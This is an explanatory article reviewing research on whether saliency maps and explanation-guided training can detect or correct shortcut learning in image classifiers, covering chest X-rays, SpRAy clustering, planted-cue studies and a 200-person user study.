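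ActDiff and GradMask improved both overlap and AUC on enlarged hearts, but AUC only slightly. When Viviano and colleagues removed the shortcut from the training data, an ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.93 with an integrated-gradients overlap of 0.42. The ActDiff network, trained on data with the shortcut, had a higher overlap of 0.58 but an AUC of only 0.73. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different test sets, but picking the one with the higher overlap would probably have meant picking the worse network.

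The masked networks show that importance on a shortcut doesn't prove that a network learned it. In the crosses task, shuffling had destroyed the box's position, so the network could not learn what it meant. The network counted the crosses in the test images correctly, yet its saliency maps still gave the box importance. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the region can also respond to similar features outside it. For example, a filter that detects the edges of a cross might also respond to the edges of a box.

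### How far the X-ray results go

Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small, the shifts between training and test images were large, and both realistic tasks were medical. The shortcut may also have been inside the marked region. Two hospitals' X-rays can differ in brightness everywhere, including over the heart, and a network could use that difference without relying on the edges. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor accuracy on new data may not always lie in a particular part of the image.

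The pneumonia results are also weak because no network had a high overlap. The scores were all between 0.02 and 0.17, and there was no control map to compare them with. The experiment shows that small differences in overlap didn't predict accuracy, but it can't show what an overlap of 0.7 would have meant.

It is also unclear why ActDiff worked. In a later search for better settings, Viviano and colleagues found a version with a slightly higher AUC on pneumonia, 0.71, in which $\lambda$ was less than a trillionth. They suspect that even tiny penalties have a strong effect when the marked regions are small. The learning rate may also explain the improvement. It sets how much the network changes at each training step, and it was almost 600 times lower than in the ordinary network. Under either explanation, the AUC improved without better-placed maps, but the penalty may have contributed little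 to the improvement.

All of these results also depended on choosing the settings with validation images in which the shortcut was reversed. When the researchers repeated the training with a fixed $\lambda$ of 1 and validation images that had the same shortcut as the training images, every method scored below 0.5 on pneumonia. On enlarged hearts, the masked method still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Ordinary training on pneumonia scored 0.92 on the validation images but 0.37 on the test images, so without data that break the shortcut, there may be no sign that the training has failed.

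### Judging a network by maps it was trained to produce

A dry run is useful only if networks that rely on the bear score much higher than networks that rely on the snow. Suppose someone trains both kinds with a penalty on importance outside the box until they all score 0.80. Some of the networks may have stopped using the snow, but you can't tell which ones from their identical scores. People can also deliberately make networks whose maps are misleading.

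When training has targeted one kind of saliency map, checking a second kind is a partial safeguard. GradMask penalises the input gradient, and on pneumonia it raised the overlap of the input gradient from 0.10 to 0.17, while the overlap of occlusion maps, which the training didn't target, stayed at 0.08. On enlarged hearts, the overlap of occlusion maps rose from 0.41 to 0.50, so some of the change there went beyond the map that GradMask penalised. Changing the image or testing on new data is still better evidence than a second map.

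A network may keep using a shortcut even after training has really shifted its evidence to the right region. Stammer and colleagues trained a network on rendered scenes in three classes. Scenes in one class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was grey in every training image but had a random colour in the test images. They then trained the network to match its Grad-CAM maps to masks of the relevant objects. The maps moved clearly onto those objects, but test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The grey colour was inside the mask, so the training did not penalise the network for using it. On a version with seven classes, the same training raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

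It worked better to use a system that first describes each object by its shape, size, colour and material, and then classifies the scene from that description. Its explanations show how much each property mattered, so people can directly correct its use of colour. Training it with the true rules for each class raised accuracy on the three-class test images from 81.7% to 91.3%. The system must be able to describe the objects reliably, which is much easier for rendered cubes than for photographs of tumours.

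### Recent results on new data

Newer studies are more favourable to training on maps than Viviano and colleagues were, but they don't show that a high score predicts accuracy. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) reports that training guided by human-marked regions improves accuracy on new kinds of data, and that supervising the difference between the maps for the two classes helps further. Those tests used artificial faces and attempts to fool iris scanners. The study also tested on chest X-rays, but they were of the same kind as the training X-rays, so they don't address Viviano and colleagues' results.

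The choice of saliency method also matters when maps are used to guide training. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) compared several methods within the same training procedure. Replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad raised accuracy on three unfamiliar photograph collections, from 38.2% to 40.5%, 39.0% to 44.5% and 46.6% to 50.2%. SmoothGrad had scored below a centred blob in Choe and colleagues' localisation test, so a method can usefully guide training even if its maps cover objects poorly. The accuracy figures don't show how much the guidance itself adds, because they only compare one guide with another.

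*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods for correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, using small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Methods that used explanations generally did better than methods that didn't. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, was the most consistent. None of the tested methods trains maps to stay inside a mask, so the results support using explanations to find and correct shortcuts rather than training for a high localisation score.

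Like Viviano and colleagues, they had too few validation images without the shortcut to choose settings reliably. Collecting more of these images would make the training easier to tune. It would also let researchers directly measure the network's accuracy when the shortcut is absent, which no localisation score does.

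## Can the check reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers already suspected a particular shortcut, such as snow, a watermark or a hospital's equipment, and designed a test for it. Computing maps for a whole dataset is appealing partly because it might expose a shortcut nobody has thought of.

The check has revealed an unsuspected shortcut at least once. Delzer and Bender mention a 2019 case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC recognised horses by a photographer's copyright tag in the corner of the picture instead of by the animal's shape. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

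The horse tag was an easy shortcut to notice once someone looked at the right maps. It was in the images the researchers examined, it took up a small area, and anyone can see that a copyright notice isn't part of a horse. Other shortcuts may lack one or more of these properties.

### Sorting the maps into groups

Someone looking through saliency maps one by one may see many that show no problem before finding the first that highlights a tag. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method from Lapuschkin and colleagues, groups similar maps so that a person only has to look at a few images from each group. Nobody has to mark a region in the images first.

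1. Compute a map $h_i$ for every image, usually one class at a time. Shrinking the maps first saves time and can make the result more robust.
2. Compute how similar each pair of maps is. One common formula is
$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$
where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps differ more. Keep the value only if one map is among the other's nearest neighbours, and otherwise set it to zero.
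3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that contains the sum of each row of $S$.
4. Find the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Row $i$ then contains a short list of coordinates for image $i$.
5. Group the images by these coordinates, either with a clustering program or by plotting them in two dimensions and drawing around the groups by hand.
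6. Look at images from each group and decide what the network used in them.

An example with four maps shows why step 4 helps. Suppose the first two maps highlight the horse and the last two highlight the tag, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero can be written as $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Each image's coordinates are its entries in these two vectors, so the first two images both get $(1,0)$ and the last two get $(0,1)$. Real maps don't divide this cleanly, but images with similar maps still end up close together.

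SpRAy can also use importance scores from a layer inside the network instead of scores for pixels. This lets it separate features that share the same place, which a localisation score can't do. Delzer and Bender show an example with handwritten digits, in which half the zeros were red and all the other digits in the dataset were white. The plotted zeros formed two groups, one in which the network used the colour and one in which it used the shape.

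### What the reproducibility study found

In their April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find which images contained a cue, so that they could correct networks that relied on it. They deliberately made the task hard. In the main version of four datasets, only 10 of the 500 training and validation images in each of the two classes went against the shortcut. The table shows how well they picked out these 10 images.

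| Class | Unusual feature of the 10 images | Images picked out | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark squares | dark background | 10 | 100% |
| Bright squares | bright background | 11 | 82% |
| Faces, not smiling | bold watermark | 30 | 20% |
| Faces, smiling | faint watermark | 12 | 58% |
| Healthy tissue | the other hospital's colour cast | no usable groups | – |
| Cancerous tissue | the other hospital's colour cast | 11 | 73% |
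| Blond or not blond | gender | no usable groups | – |

The method worked well only on the squares, which were simple artificial images. Its poor result on watermarks is the most surprising, because SpRAy's best-known success was finding a tag in the corner of horse pictures. Delzer and Bender point out that their watermark was in every picture and only its opacity varied, whereas the horse tag was either present or absent. With only 10 unusual images in a class, there may also have been too few similar maps to form a group.

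Even these results required a lot of manual work. Clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images and drew the groups by hand. The choice of layer mattered most. For the squares, a layer in the middle of the network worked better than one near the output, but the reverse was usually true for the other datasets. One of the two plotting programs also tended to split the large group into several, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for and could keep adjusting the settings until it appeared. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

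On the other hand, SpRAy twice grouped images by features that Delzer and Bender hadn't planned. Some of the tissue images had a black bar across part of the picture, and by chance all of these were in the healthy class. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. It also grouped the blond and non-blond faces by background colour instead of gender. These groups were a nuisance for Delzer and Bender, but they are the kind of lead that the method is supposed to give someone looking for unsuspected shortcuts. Nobody tested whether the networks' predictions changed without the bar or with a different background, so neither feature is a confirmed shortcut.

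### Cues hidden from the user

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested more directly whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know about it. As in other planted-cue experiments, they added cues to training images, but they also asked what a person would see on images without the cue. They used hand X-rays, which the network sorted into five age groups; knee X-rays, which it graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. For example, every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group had the tag.

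To make sure that a network relied on the cue, they took images that had no cue and that the network didn't assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many moved to that class. If $x^+$ is image $x$ with the cue added, $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $j$ is the cue's class, the score is

$$P\big(f(x^+) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

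They then compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM). By their rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, values from 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and values above 0.75 high similarity. An ideal map gives importance only to the cue. The three comparisons that matter most here are:

- *Known cue.* How similar is the reliant network's map of an image with the cue to the ideal map? A high value is good.
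- *False alarm.* How similar is the normal network's map of an image with the cue to the same ideal map? A high value is bad, because the map suggests reliance on a cue that the network ignores.
- *Unknown cue.* How similar are the reliant and normal networks' maps of an image without the cue? A high value is bad, because a person who sees only such images would have little chance of telling the networks apart.

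The table gives the results for the tag.

| Images and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Knees, known cue | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, false alarm | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
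| Knees, unknown cue | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, false alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs, unknown cue | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

When a map marks a tag as important, that is weak evidence that the network relies on it. For a known tag, the reliant network's maps matched the ideal map fairly well, but the normal network's maps were not much further from it. The difference was 0.09 to 0.21 on the hands and at most 0.07 on the dogs, where the normal network's input gradient maps were actually closer to the ideal. Some methods may mark a tag because it has sharp edges, whether or not the network uses it.

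A false alarm, however, is fairly easy to resolve. Once a map has drawn attention to the tag, someone can paste the tag onto other images and see whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their networks. A missed shortcut is worse because nobody has a reason to run that test.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. Even when the image contained the cue, similarity to the ideal map was only between 0.13 and 0.35. One possible reason is that blurring removes edges, so a method that favours edges would mark the sharp object in front. (For the hand X-rays, another table in the paper's appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same measure. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the result for blur is less certain than the result for the tag.)

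When the cue is visible, they recommend using images that contain it and computing maps for the class it indicates. Both steps require already suspecting the cue. For example, if a tag on an X-ray of an adult's hand makes the network predict "pre-puberty", the map for the correct age group may not reveal that the tag caused the error.

### Does the unknown-cue measure support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps don't reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know about it and only has images without it. But for three of the four methods, the unknown-cue values for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity, or just above it, by their own rule of thumb. So the reliant network's maps were quite different from the normal network's, while the conclusion seems to depend on their being similar. Only guided backpropagation, with values from 0.64 to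 0.75, gave clearly similar maps for both networks, and its maps often barely change even when the weights are random.

The low values don't show that the maps contain a warning either. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starts may also produce different maps, particularly with noisy methods such as the input gradient. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition but don't report how similar the maps of two normal networks were. If that similarity was also about 0.38, the tag left no detectable trace in the maps, whereas if it was 0.80, the tag changed them considerably.

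Even a considerable change might not help in practice. The unknown-cue measure compares two networks, but an engineer checking a classifier usually has no normal copy to compare it with. She would have to recognise from a single network's maps that something was wrong. The measure provides little evidence about whether she could, so the better evidence for the conclusion comes from an experiment with people.

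### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to use. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, about possible cues. The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only the predictions.

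The first kind of explanation was saliency maps, made with SmoothGrad. The second ranked the training images by their influence on the prediction. The third, TCAV, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. The user collects images that contain the concept and trains a simple classifier to distinguish the network's internal activations for these images from those for other images. This gives a direction in the activations that represents the concept, and TCAV measures how much the class score rises in that direction.

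The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only median below 3 was for people who saw TCAV and knew about the possible cues. No explanation led people to reject the reliant network when they didn't know about the cues, and people who saw saliency maps didn't reject it even when they knew.

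The maps may still have had some effect. People who had not been told about cues gave the reliant network a median rating of 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 when they saw only the predictions. They gave the normal network a 4 in both cases. Perhaps some noticed that the maps looked odd. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people were undecided about a network they should have rejected. Influential training images also lowered the rating, but people who saw them gave the normal network a 3 as well, so the lower rating doesn't show that they could tell the networks apart.

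TCAV requires someone to think of a concept and collect images of it, so it doesn't solve the problem of unsuspected shortcuts. OSCAR has a similar limitation. When Adebayo and colleagues compared TCAV scores only for parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between the networks that relied on a shortcut and the normal ones. A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so nobody has to choose them. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

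### A reply: the maps contain more than people can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They tested the measures on made-up heatmaps for networks that name simple shapes. Some heatmaps were ideal, marking a planted stripe for networks that relied on it and the shape for normal networks, and others were pure noise. On the known-cue measure, the noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal maps. On the unknown-cue measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure hardly distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. Values this high also show that the rule of thumb for weak and high similarity doesn't apply to every kind of map, and that SSIM needs a baseline from the same setting.

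Their alternative is to see whether a program can tell reliant networks from normal ones by their explanations.

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted cue and 100 that don't, each from a different random start.
2. Compute explanations with 70 networks of each kind, and train a second classifier, the detector, to tell from one explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, using new images.

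The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The detector is trained on many networks and tested on others it hasn't seen, so ordinary differences between random initializations can't produce a high score. This addresses the main weakness of the unknown-cue measure.

The score also has a basis in information theory. For a detector that is as good as possible, the average loss in bits would be

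$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of network. It is 0 if both kinds produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. Real detectors were usually not accurate enough for this formula to hold, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

They tried this on two collections of simple images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The table shows the detector's accuracy on maps from integrated gradients. The last two columns cover only images without the cue.

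| Images and cue | All images | Cue's class, no cue | Other classes, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 100% | 98.4% |

Maps of images without the cue can contain a lot of information about whether a network relies on it. On 3dshapes, the detector was almost always right even for images from classes that never had the cue in training. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that a person could have used. They suggest that learning a shortcut for one class can affect the features a network extracts from unrelated classes.

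This weakens the claim that maps carry no information about an unknown cue, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to find one. The detector was trained on 140 networks whose reliance on that cue was already known, and Cardozo and colleagues trained a new detector for each cue. You could build one for the hospital tag only if you already suspected the tag, and then it would be much easier to add the tag to some images and see whether the predictions change. The experiment also used very simple pictures and didn't test whether people could learn to read the maps. A detector that recognised reliance on cues it wasn't trained on would be far more useful, but these results don't show that one is possible.

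### When the cue is missing from the images

A saliency map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. A simple formula shows how completely a shortcut can stay hidden. Suppose a network's score for "pre-puberty" is

$$S = s + 4\max(0,\, t - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the evidence from the bones and $t$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the corner of the X-ray resembles a hospital tag. With a tag, $t$ is 1 and the score rises by 2. Without a tag, $t$ is 0 and the score is just $s$. A tiny change to a corner pixel leaves $t$ below 0.5, so the input gradient there is zero. Covering the corner with a grey square also leaves the score unchanged, provided the square doesn't look like a tag. The map is then the same as for a network whose score is always $s$, and both networks get the same localisation score on every X-ray without a tag. A larger sample doesn't help unless it includes tagged X-rays.

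Real networks don't follow this formula exactly. A network that can use the tag needs to learn less about the bones, so $s$ will probably differ too, and Cardozo and colleagues' detectors may have picked up that difference. A network may also treat the missing tag as evidence against the class, and a map could then mark the empty corner. But Zhou and colleagues found that maps are often worse at marking a missing watermark than a visible one, and a person who saw an empty corner marked as important might well assume that the map was wrong.

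In an October 2025 experiment with photographs, Bacha and George (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to use the square, so it often labelled sheep as cows in the test images, which had no squares. For one of these mistakes, the Grad-CAM map highlighted mainly the sheep. If the sheep had been the marked region, the map would probably have scored well, and it would have contained no sign of the red square.

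To find the cause, Bacha and George looked for the training images that had most influenced the prediction. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on image $z$ with respect to the network's weights. The loss measures how wrong the network is, and the gradient gives the direction in which the weights would have to change to affect it. For a training image $z$ and a test image $z'$, they computed

$$c(z, z') = \frac{g(z) \cdot g(z')}{\lVert g(z) \rVert\, \lVert g(z') \rVert}$$

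If $c$ is high, a small training step that reduces the loss on the training image also reduces it on the test image. The derivative of $c$ with respect to the pixels of the training image gives a saliency map of the training image instead of the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map shown for one of them was brightest on the square.

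Bacha and George also tested whether these maps mark pixels that matter for training. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of pixels in an influential image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained the network on the result for one more step. This reduced the loss on the test image by an average of 0.078 over 1,000 pairs of images, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels increased it by 0.083. The maps clearly outperformed random selection when the researchers kept 10% to 60% of the pixels, but not when they kept 70%.

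The sheep experiment demonstrates the problem well, but it is weaker evidence that the remedy finds unknown shortcuts. The paper's main example is a single misclassified photograph, and Bacha and George already knew about the red square. When they increased the share of sheep images with the square in a further test, accuracy on sheep fell and the square's importance in the maps rose, which suggests that the example wasn't a fluke. Someone who didn't know about the square would still have to notice it in the training images and realise that it mattered, which is easy for a bright red square but much harder for a slight blur.

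Running the ordinary check on training images as well as test images would be simpler. If a network learned to use a tag, the tag must have been in its training data, so maps of those images have a chance of marking it. The drawback is that the network may have memorised some of these images. SpRAy could help to sort the maps, although Delzer and Bender's results suggest that it would often miss a subtle cue.

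In the sheep experiment, the test accuracy had already revealed a problem, because the network kept labeling sheep as cows. But a shortcut may not lower test accuracy. Suppose a network can estimate the age of a hand quite well from the bones but predicts "pre-puberty" whenever an X-ray contains the tag. On a test set without tags, its accuracy would be good and its saliency maps would highlight the bones. The problem would appear only when a hospital that tags all its X-rays started using the network on adults.
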